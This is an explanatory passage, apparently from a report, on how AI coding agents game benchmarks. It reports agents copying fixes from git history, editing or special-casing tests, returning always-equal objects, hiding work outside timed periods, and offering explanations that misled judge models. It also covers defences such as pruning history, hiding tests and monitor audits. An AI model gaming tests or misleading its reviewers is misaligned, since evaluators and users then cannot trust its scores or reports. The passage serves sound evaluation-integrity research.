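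*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark for GPU code, documented further ways to move work out of the measured period. In one, the code recorded a sequence of GPU operations for later replay. The recording pass did the calculation and filled in the correct output. The timed replays contained no work, so they took almost no time. In another, the code returned an object that calculated its values only when the grader compared it with the correct answer, after the timing had ended. Like the always-equal object, it exploited the ability of a comparison to run the submission's own code. To counter such exploits, the benchmark disables extra streams, checks for tampering with the timer, copies the inputs afresh between runs and runs each submission in a separate process.

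## Fixes left in the repository's history, 2025

An agent that finds the correct fix doesn't need to tamper with tests or clocks, because even a sound grader will accept it. SWE-bench's builders copied each project's full history after programmers had repaired the bugs, so agents could find the fixes there.

### Why resetting a repository leaves later commits in place

Most software projects record their changes with git, a program that stores the history in a hidden directory named .git beside the project's files. Each saved state, called a commit, holds the contents of every file, a message from the programmer, and the identifier of the previous commit. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) describes this history as a graph whose links run from newer commits to older ones.

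Because the links only run backwards, git needs starting points. A branch names the newest commit in a line of work and moves forward when someone adds a commit. A tag is a name that normally stays on one commit, such as a release. Git also keeps a reflog, a local list of the commits that each branch has pointed to. A commit is reachable if git can get to it by following links from one of these starting points.

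Suppose the repository that contains the days-in-a-month function has five commits, A to E. The task starts at C. Commit D adds the missing leap-year rules, and E is tagged as release 2.0. The main branch also points to E. When the task's builders reset the branch to C, git rewrites the files on disk and moves the branch name. The ordinary history listing now shows only C, B and A, but the tag still leads to E, and from there to D. The agent can see both by asking git to list the history of every branch and tag.

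Deleting the tag is not enough, because the reflog still records that the branch once pointed to E. If the builders also clear the reflog, D and E become unreachable, but git keeps them on disk, by default for at least two weeks, in case someone removed them by mistake. Anyone who knows D's identifier can still display that commit, and git has a command that lists unreachable objects. The fix stays on disk until git prunes those objects, or deletes them from its database.

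Some builders insert a bug into working code, which can leave the fix in the commit where the task starts rather than in a later one. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, the SWE-smith tasks added each bug as an uncommitted change. One command showed the agent exactly what the builders had broken, and another restored the original code. Deleting every later commit would not have removed the fix.

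### The discovery in SWE-bench Verified

In early September 2025, Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, wrote on GitHub that his group had found multiple loopholes in SWE-bench Verified (The Star, *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn*, 2025). His post became known as SWE-bench issue 465. An earlier warning had appeared in a post on the website bayes.net.

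In the example that drew the most attention, Claude 4 Sonnet had to fix a bug in version 5.2.4 of pytest. The model searched the repository's history and found the fix. It then wrote that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same change.

Members of the SWE-bench team responded publicly that this was an ordinary bug, which they had since patched. They already had code to remove later history and had believed it removed enough. They had also read many transcripts without noticing the problem. One member said the team had missed it because only the more recent models exploited it, perhaps because they had learned reward hacking in training.

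The team also said that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. A critic replied that the team had called its own search quick and preliminary and had no automatic way to check existing transcripts, but still thought the estimate was probably right. Other participants questioned whether looking up the fix was cheating, since a sensible programmer checks whether someone has already fixed a bug. However, the benchmark is meant to measure how an agent would handle a new bug that nobody has fixed yet.

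The patch removed later history from the images, the stored file systems from which evaluators start each container. Evaluators who had already downloaded the old images still had the leak. Jain mentions in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding company Cursor was still using pre-patch images when it reran benchmarks in 2026, and that SWE-bench did further cleanup early that year. The developer IQuestLab also evaluated a model without cleaning the repositories. Readers of its published transcripts found the model looking up later commits that contained the fixes.

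### The review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, searched its own evaluation records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman introduced the results in November 2025. CAISI gave language models the transcripts to read, along with the reference patches so that they could recognize a copied answer. It combined the judgements of several models, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

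The records for SWE-bench Verified covered 498 tasks, each attempted once by each of five models: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install packages. In two runs, o3 read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix and used it in a successful solution. CAISI describes o3 downloading code from GitHub and installing the latest release of a library to read its source. Hamin and Edelman report the rate of two cases in 2,490 runs (0.08%) as 0.1% and call it a lower bound.

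Prompted by other SWE-bench users' findings, CAISI also checked whether agents had looked at later commits in the local history. Opus 4 had done so in some runs, but it never viewed the reference patch for its own task. In one run, it searched the history for a string of numbers related to the tests and found a later commit that changed how the project tested the formatting of small decimals. Such a commit can still help an agent because it may reveal what the hidden tests expect.

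These low rates fit the SWE-bench team's account, but they are weak evidence about any other model. Both successful lookups came from o3, so its rate was 0.4%, and the other four models lowered the average. Opus 4 copied no fixes in 498 runs, but its true rate could still have been as high as about 0.6%. The count also left out unsuccessful cheating, which CAISI found was much more common across its benchmarks. For example, o3 tried to make the tests import a newer installed copy of the code. All five models dated from 2025, and an open leak can matter more when a later model searches more thoroughly.

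CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. It recommends that other evaluators remove git histories and other files that leak solutions, review transcripts with AI tools, and state clearly in the prompt what agents may do. If agents often break a rule, an automated judge can mark those runs as failures. CAISI also wants benchmark developers to specify whether agents should have internet access. It had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified without it.

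CAISI's Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. By this definition, Claude 4 Sonnet's pytest solution is cheating even if no instruction forbade the search, because the score no longer measures the ability to repair code. CAISI adds that such shortcuts make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

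### The same leak in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem. To measure its effect, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran each model in the public containers and in cleaned copies with identical working files but no later history. They turned off internet access in both so the agents could not get the fix from GitHub instead.

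| Model | Tasks solved, public containers | Tasks solved, cleaned containers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

Most of the other models changed by about a point or less, which is within ordinary variation between runs. The average effect was therefore modest, but the ranking was unreliable. Qwen3-Coder Next scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 in the public containers but 7 points lower than Opus 4.6 in the cleaned ones. Its score in the cleaned containers was close to the 44.3% its developer had published.

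Gupta and colleagues also counted the successful runs in which an agent displayed the exact commit with the reference patch. These made up 4.67% of tasks for Opus 4.6, less than the drop in its score, and 4.32% for Sonnet 4.6, slightly more than its drop of 3.66 points. The count can understate the benefit of seeing the fix, because it misses agents that read it through a merge, a release or a listing of many commits at once. It can also overstate the benefit, because an agent may look at the fix for a bug it would have repaired anyway.

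The effect of the leak also depended on the prompt. With its usual prompt, Qwen3.6 27B solved 51.40% of the tasks in the public containers and 49.68% in the cleaned ones. When the researchers told it to inspect the git history before editing any file, it solved 66.81% in the public containers. An evaluator could therefore find almost no effect from a leak with one prompt and a large effect after adding a reasonable-sounding instruction.

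Datacurve, which built the competing benchmark DeepSWE, reported a higher rate of copying. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve's audit marked more than 12% of the reviewed SWE-Bench Pro runs by Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as cheating because the agents had retrieved the merged fix. Datacurve had a commercial interest in finding faults in the older benchmark, but its figure could also be higher because a reviewer reading the whole transcript can catch copying that a search for one commit would miss.

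A similar fault affected SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection of tasks in several programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the code for building its containers removed later history only from Python repositories. From the others, it removed just the link to the original server, leaving the local commits in place. Agents could find the number of a pull request (a proposed change on GitHub) in the task description and search the history for it. After cleanup, the share of the 300 tasks solved fell by 8.0 percentage points for Opus 4.7 and 5.0 for Kimi 2.6. None of the eight models improved. Each comparison used a single run per task, so the smaller drops may be partly chance.

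### The Center for AI Safety's repair

When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, prepared SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard, it found agents taking fixes from the repository's history and from GitHub. CAIS describes its changes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. While building the container, its software moves the original .git directory to an obscurely named location among the system's files. It then creates a new repository with a single commit, which is what the agent sees when it uses git. The script that runs the tests restores the original history before grading.

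CAIS also blocks five GitHub addresses by changing the container's hosts file, which the system consults when it looks up a website's address.

Both measures stop an agent that runs ordinary git commands or tries to download the published fix from GitHub, but neither makes the answer inaccessible. The old history is still in the agent's container, and a search of the whole disk could find it because git directories contain files with standard names. An agent with administrator rights could undo the change to the hosts file, and other websites may hold copies of the code. CAIS warns that more powerful models may find ways around its fixes, and that the official images for Harbor, the evaluation framework it used, may still have the original leak.

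### What each remedy leaves exposed

Evaluators can keep the answer out of the local history in several ways, which differ in what they leave in the container and how much ordinary use of git they prevent.

| Remedy | What the agent may still find | Ordinary use that it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid certain git commands | The whole history, through other commands | Searching past changes |
| Delete branches, tags and server links | Commits in the reflog, and unreachable commits on disk | Very little |
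| Also clear the reflog and prune | Answers in commits from before the task | Very little |
| Move the history and start a new repository | The whole history, at its new location | All earlier history |
| Delete the history and start a new repository | Nothing in git beyond the starting files | All earlier history |

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that forbade the two git commands most often used to read past commits. Where the agent's settings could not block these commands, the evaluators searched the transcript afterwards and counted any successful run that contained one as a failure. This penalizes an agent that used the command only to check when a function last changed. The search also misses other git commands, or a short program, that can read the same data. Forišek found the same weakness in contest judges that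 searched for forbidden commands.

Pruning removes the data, but evaluators have to check that it worked. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) deleted the fix and everything after it, pruned the unreachable objects, and then checked whether any later commits remained. They cancelled 12 runs before the agent started because some did. A later audit of 386 transcripts found 5 more runs in which the agent displayed an older commit that changed one of the files in the reference patch. The researchers excluded these runs as leaks, though the commits predated the task and were a legitimate part of its history.

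Such cases are hard to classify. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug description suggested that an old fault had returned, so the agent searched the history for the earlier repair. It found a commit with exactly the change it needed and followed it almost line for line. A good programmer might do the same in daily work. But the result shows only that the agent could find and adapt an earlier repair. To test whether it could have worked out the change itself, an evaluator needs a repository without that commit.

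A new repository with only one commit keeps the agent from finding fixes in the original history. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark about removing obsolete code, also gives every visible file the same date, because the agent could use recent dates to tell which files the builders had changed. Without the original history, the agent can't find out who wrote a line, why they wrote it or which change introduced a fault. Some software also works out its version number from git tags, so building or testing it may fail without them. Restoring the original history for grading avoids that problem, but if the tests run in the same environment, the submitted code can read the history while they run.

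Nobody has shown how much losing the earlier commits lowers scores. Gupta and colleagues told agents to inspect the history only in the public containers, where it included the fixes, so their results cannot separate the benefit of seeing earlier commits from the benefit of seeing the fix. Pruning is probably the better compromise for a benchmark meant to resemble everyday work, but deleting all the history is safer for testing whether an agent can devise a repair unaided.

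Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes how the software company Superconductor pruned the repository history in a benchmark built from its own code. Agents had retrieved the human solution in 49 of 339 runs and reused it directly in 32 of those runs. The company kept the history from before each task, deleted the rest and blocked GitHub. When it repeated the runs, its audit found no sign of the solution or any later commit. Grok 4.5 in the Cursor harness fell from first place to eighth. Only two agents tried to download more history after finding it missing.

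Cleaning the local history does not remove copies elsewhere. *Avalon-M1* reports rebuilding its training repositories so that nothing later than the task remained reachable in them, then auditing 66 sessions on one set of tasks, OpenSWE. In 24 sessions, the agent had downloaded the repository or the published fix from GitHub.

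## Experiments on hiding and locking tests, October 2025–June 2026

Evaluators found the leaks in repository histories after agents had used them. Between October 2025 and June 2026, several research groups ran experiments in which they controlled agents' access to the tests. They hid the tests, locked them or left them open, and counted how often agents passed without doing the task.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

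On an ordinary task, someone has to read a passing program to find out whether it is honest work or a hack. *ImpossibleBench*, published in October 2025, avoids this by changing the tests so that they contradict the task description. A "one-off" change alters a single expected value, such as from 29 to 30 for February 2024 in the days-in-a-month function. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds another with a different answer, so the function would have to return both 29 and 30 for the same input. The agent is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if it finds a faulty one. An agent that obeys will fail, so every pass counts as a hack.

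The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 make these changes to tasks from SWE-bench Verified and to hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They discarded a SWE-bench change if the reference patch or an empty patch still passed, which left 349 tasks in each version. They could not run the same check on the 103 contest problems, which had no standard solutions. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they received a report of the failures after each attempt.

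GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered value.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their hacks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including the always-equal objects described earlier and functions that record earlier calls so that a second identical call can return a different answer.

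Some agents hacked only after honest attempts had failed. In a Django task described in *ImpossibleBench*, a test required one value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 recognized the contradiction, noted that it must not modify the tests and submitted a correct implementation of the feature. After five failed attempts, it passed the test by wrapping the value in an object that compares equal to any string.

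These rates come from tasks the models could not complete honestly, and would probably be much lower on ordinary tasks. The models also date from 2025. *CheatBench* (2026) planted clues to the answers in tasks such as designing proteins and working out where a photograph was taken. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found.

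### What hiding and locking the tests changed

*ImpossibleBench* compared three levels of access to tests on the SWE-bench tasks. With full access, agents could read and edit the tests. With read-only access, they could read the tests, but the grader undid any edits before scoring. In the third condition, they could not see the tests.

Hiding the tests cut the hack rate to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and prevented hacks that edited the tests. It worked especially well on Opus 4.1, which mostly hacked that way. Read-only access didn't stop agents from special-casing the tests or returning objects that compare equal to anything, which require only knowing what a test checks.

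The result for hidden tests partly follows from the design. An agent that has never seen a test that requires 30 days for February 2024 has no reason to return 30. The few agents that passed without seeing the tests had mostly written code general enough to handle unexpected checks, and it is hard to call that a hack. The experiment shows that hiding the tests removes the information these hacks need. It did not measure whether agents stopped looking for shortcuts, or how they would have behaved if the hidden tests had leaked.

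The lower scores on the original tasks have several possible causes, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) helps to explain them. In one experiment, agents handled a series of requests in the same repository, with the tests from earlier requests either visible or hidden. The visible tests kept agents from breaking features that already worked. They also revealed names, call formats and conventions that later tests relied on. Without this information, an agent can write reasonable code that fails because it chose a different name, and in that case the task description is at fault.

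The loss of honest performance may also be smaller than the drop in scores, because hiding the tests would remove passes obtained by hacking too. *ImpossibleBench* ran automated monitors on passing attempts at the original tasks, with the tests open, and the monitors flagged some of them. The researchers read a sample of the flagged attempts and found that most were real hacks.

Some measures reduced hacking without changing agents' access to the tests. On the conflicting contest problems, the strictest of four prompts reduced GPT-5's hack rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still hacked 33% of the time. Wording mattered less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Giving agents the option to report a faulty task and end the run reduced the rate on the same tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on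 Opus 4.1. A developer who relies on such measures has to test them again on each new model.

Feedback had a smaller effect in the other direction. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the average hack rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Four files and at most ten held-out cases

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark first released in November 2025, to study hacking on problems that agents can usually solve honestly. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and, for each one, gave the agent a directory with four files: the problem statement, an empty solution, a list of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent had ten minutes and could read, edit or run any of the files. Without telling the agent, the researchers had held out a random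 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten, as hidden tests.

They compared three ways of detecting hacks. The first flagged any program that passed all the visible cases but failed a held-out one. The second flagged any change to the case list or the test script. In the third, a language model classified the final program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here is a partial method that happens to work on many cases, such as solving small inputs properly and returning 0 for all large ones. People then reviewed the flagged programs.

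Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests contained errors or accepted only one of several valid answers. The following counts cover the other 145, which were clear, and combine the results for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test result | Legitimate attempts | Heuristics | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 263 | 3 | 1 |
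| Passed visible tests, failed a held-out test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Failed a visible test | 132 | 25 | 2 |

The held-out tests exposed only two of the five hacks. Two others had already failed a visible test, because Claude had hardcoded only some of the cases. In the fifth, Gemini edited the test script, but its program was correct and passed the original tests. The held-out tests also flagged four programs that weren't hacks, each of which failed just one test because it was too slow or missed an unusual case.

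The judge did better. With GPT-5 as the judge, Gabor and colleagues found one false alarm and no missed hacks in Codex's and Claude Code's attempts at the clear problems. However, they did not review every program the judge accepted, so it may have missed some hacks. Checking for edited files also raised false alarms, because Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its program had passed.

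The held-out cases added little partly because they came from the same pool as the visible ones. They can catch a program that stores the visible answers, but a heuristic that works on most of the pool will probably work on them too. A heuristic that gives wrong answers on 5% of the pool has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing ten random held-out cases, and less than a 1% chance of passing 100. But if the heuristic gets every case in the pool right, adding more cases from it will not help. Gabor and colleagues blame a poor selection of test cases for the three heuristics that passed everything, and suggest having an advanced model write more comprehensive tests.

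This result therefore shouldn't discourage developers from using larger or independently written hidden suites to check correctness. Such suites would catch more heuristics, but they would also fail more programs written as honest attempts, so someone would still have to read the code to identify hacks. The sample of hacks was also small, and the judge's task was easier than reviewing changes to a large repository.

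The three agents hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 attempts on the ambiguous problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the clear ones. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hardcode an answer the tests require when that answer is valid than when it is wrong. They also note that many hacks in *ImpossibleBench* corrected a faulty test, which a user might welcome even though the instructions forbade it.

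### What the visible–hidden gap measures

SpecBench, from May 2026, has 30 tasks ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel, with an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests each. The visible tests mostly check single features, while the hidden tests check features in combination. For each program, Zhao and colleagues report the gap in pass rates (visible minus hidden).

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run selected the table version because it compared versions only by their visible scores.

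| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 | Deliberate exploit |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features did not work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepted invalid programs |

The database had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate and found deliberate exploits rare across the benchmark, but they still count the whole gap as reward hacking.

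Claude's C Compiler is a stronger counterexample to that definition. Claude Opus 4.6 built it under human supervision for another project, using different tests. Nobody optimized it against SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap cannot come from gaming them. It passed more than 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs. Most of its failures were on tests that required it to reject invalid C code, which its development tests had not covered.

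A harder hidden suite can produce a gap even when the program's faults are ordinary mistakes. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will pass about 95% of the tests that use one feature, but only 0.95^4, or 81%, of those that need four, a gap of about 14 points. A program that fails every test has no gap. Zhao and colleagues' specification does require the features to work together, and their reference programs pass both suites, so a gap is good evidence of incomplete work, but it does not show why the work is incomplete.

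Showing agents more of the hidden suite's requirements had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. It barely changed on several other tasks, probably because the agents could not build the combinations even when they knew about them.

Khalifa and colleagues treat a difference between visible and hidden test results as a reason to look more closely. In their HumanEval experiment, they showed the model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They then gave both sets of tests to a monitor, and counted a program that passed the visible tests as a hack only if the monitor confirmed that it was one.

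*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a more direct way to find out why an agent's visible score exceeds its true performance. In a simulated office task, an agent had to reconcile six delivery orders, and its visible score was the share of listed orders it had marked complete. Three scripted runs each scored 100% with only half the orders correct. One run contained honest mistakes, one marked unfinished orders as complete, and one removed unfinished orders from the list. Kezendirane then undid each suspected manipulation and recalculated the score. The honest run stayed at 100%, while the other two fell to 50%. For a coding agent, restoring the original test runner and grading again can serve the same purpose.

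### Hidden tests that accept wrong code

Even perfect secrecy cannot make a weak test reject a bad patch. Two studies measured how often SWE-bench's tests accept incorrect code.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would still pass the tests. The model had up to three rounds per task and could use the failure logs from the first round in later rounds. It succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified (reported as 28.5%), nine of them in the first round. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, it succeeded in a single attempt on 4 of the 16 tasks where the attack could run properly.

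These rates have wide margins of error, and the SWE-bench sample covered only two of the benchmark's twelve repositories. But a more persistent attacker or a better model could find weaknesses in more tasks. In training, each of these tasks could reward the model for an incorrect patch even if the tests never leaked.

To see whether this affects real scores, Rajan compared results from 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that people had rated similarly difficult, pass rates were 14.14 points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35. Weak tests could explain the difference, but those tasks may also have been easier in ways the raters missed. The comparison does not show that the submitted models were trying to exploit the tests.

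In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 submitted patches from the top 30 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

The researchers built the stronger tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code that the reference patch affected but the existing tests did not run. Because a test can run a line of code without checking its result, errors could still go unnoticed. In the second stage, a model therefore wrote plausible but wrong versions of the reference patch, and whenever one passed the tests, a model wrote a new test to reject it. This second stage increased the number of tasks with stronger tests from 198 to 251.

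In one Django task, for example, the program passes a database password to a command that accepts only text, so the reference patch converts the password first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would have failed with a numerical password. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Most of these look like ordinary programming mistakes, which hiding or locking the tests would not have prevented.

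Stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests required details specific to the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they corrected those tests by hand. If they had excluded those tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15%. In Rajan's audit, 65 of 105 model-written tests with a clear result failed on the reference patch itself. A language-model judge had approved many such tests after only reading them, so developers need to run new tests on a known correct solution before using them.

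A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. In 97 of 150 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro, Yu and colleagues found accepted patches that failed their stronger tests, a larger share than on SWE-bench Verified. They sampled only tasks that at least one system had passed, which may account for some of the difference.

### Isolation or judges

The best evidence for isolation here is the near-zero hack rate in *ImpossibleBench* when the tests were hidden. Isolation can work without anyone recognizing a particular trick, whereas a judge has to detect each one. The judges in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86–89% of hacks on contest problems, but detection was harder on the repository tasks from SWE-bench, where Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

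Some agents gave explanations that misled the judge. In one task, the agent had to make Django stop relying on outdated names for database settings. It first wrote code that preferred the new names, as the task required. When an altered test failed, it changed the code to prefer the old names and described the change as backward compatibility, which the judge accepted.

Monitors can also miss unfamiliar tricks. In Kezendirane's office task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 runs with a known kind of manipulation and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. A simple program with two rules caught all 14 and also had one false alarm. Kezendirane then tested a trick that neither the rules nor the prompt mentioned, in which the agent raised its score by completing orders that were not part of the task. Gemini usually described the action correctly but flagged none of 25 new runs.

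EvilGenie provides the main evidence for using judges. In it, GPT-5 identified hacks and heuristics that the held-out tests missed. A judge can also distinguish an honest mistake from a hack when both fail the same hidden test, and it can work while the tests remain visible, as they usually are in everyday programming. Isolation doesn't stop an agent from special-casing the visible tests, although code that does this will usually fail good hidden tests.

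Isolation is the better first defence for grades and training rewards, because a judge that misses a third or more of the hacks would still let many of them earn full marks. Judges are more useful for finding out why a program failed and for reviewing programs that passed. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a first filter, so that the judge has fewer programs to read. But if the judge read only the programs that failed those tests, it would miss the three heuristics that passed them all.

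## Answers remembered from training and tests guessed from clues, 2025–2026

Removing later commits, network access and hidden tests from a container does not prevent contamination, because the model stores what it remembers from training in its weights. The grader accepts a remembered fix like any other correct patch, and the transcript contains no forbidden command.

Outside researchers rarely have access to a commercial model's training data, so they test for memorized answers indirectly. They ask the model for details that the prompt does not contain, and check whether it does better on old public tasks than on similar tasks that are less likely to be in its training data.

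### Naming the faulty file

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a repository's name and an issue's text, and asked which file needed to change. The models had no access to the code or a list of files. On SWE-bench Verified, they named a correct file 60–76% of the time. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, accuracy stayed below 53%.

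An experienced Django programmer could also name many of Django's files without remembering a particular fix. Liang and colleagues therefore tried more recent issues from SWE-bench's own twelve repositories. Accuracy was 50–68%, so a good part of the advantage remained on issues outside the benchmark.

The issue text can also identify the file. A simple search found a file path or an import statement in 27% of the Verified issues, and excluding those issues did not change the ranking of the task sets. However, the search may have missed some clues. *Agentless* (2024) classified the tasks in the smaller set SWE-bench Lite and found that around half of the issues gave the file's location.

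Liang and colleagues ran another test whose results are harder to explain by familiarity with a project. They deleted the functions that the reference patch changes, asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file, and measured the share of five-token sequences (tokens are words or pieces of words) that matched the human version. The highest share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on other projects.

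In a third test, the models received only the lines before the changed code and had to continue them. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. A changed passage can be a single predictable line, and this test had no comparison set, so the share that reflects memory is unknown.

In December 2025, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan repeated the file-naming test with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* They compared SWE-bench Verified with five other Python projects from BeetleBox and with SWE-rebench, a collection that keeps adding recent tasks. Each cell in the table lists the figure for Claude 3.5 first, then the figure for Claude 3.7.

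| Task set | Named every edited file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues | 65.0%, 63.2% | 72.8%, 71.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025, 109 issues | 17.4%, 19.3% | 34.9%, 38.5% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025, 50 issues | 12.0%, 8.0% | 34.0%, 30.0% |
| BeetleBox, 500 issues | 12.2%, 12.0% | 43.0%, 44.6% |

The paper's summary reports that the models performed three times better on SWE-bench Verified and were six times better at finding edited files. Both results come from the same file-naming test, in which the models did not repair anything. The factor of three compares SWE-bench Verified with SWE-rebench. The factor of six compares it with BeetleBox, though the published figures give a little over five.

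Part of the larger ratio is probably due to SWE-bench Verified having easier tasks. Naming every file that a fix changes is harder when there are several. The scores for naming every file and for naming at least one differ by about 8 points on SWE-bench Verified but by more than 30 on BeetleBox, which suggests that the BeetleBox fixes changed more files. If naming one correct file is enough, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mostly simple bugs in a few well-known repositories.

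But easier tasks cannot explain everything. When Prathifkumar and colleagues also supplied a list of the repository's files, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 87.2% of the January SWE-rebench issues and 83.6% of the Verified ones. Without the list, its accuracy fell to 34.9% on SWE-rebench but only to 72.8% on Verified. The model had evidently learned how SWE-bench's projects arrange their files. It could have learned this from the projects' code, so the result is weaker evidence that it had memorized the fixes.

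### Disguising the repository

If familiarity raises scores, making a repository look unfamiliar should lower them. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a translation layer between the agent and the code. The layer might, for example, rename Django's `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looked, and it translated the agent's commands back before they ran. The researchers also reordered functions, rewrote code near the bug without changing its behaviour, and reworded the issue.

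With all four changes, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT 5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. It fell by 14.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the researchers tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. New names alone lowered the first three models' rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rephrasing the issue lowered DeepSeek's rate by 2 points and did not lower the rate of either GPT model.

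New names might also make the code harder for anyone to understand, since `LedgerSuite` describes a set of database queries poorly. Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. A loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the check supports the memory explanation but doesn't settle it.

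The models mainly got worse at navigating the repository. More than 80% of the extra actions went into searching, reading and probing. On one Django issue, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch. All four models kept most of their scores, so familiarity with the repository's surface explains only part of their ability.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

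OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django might have added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

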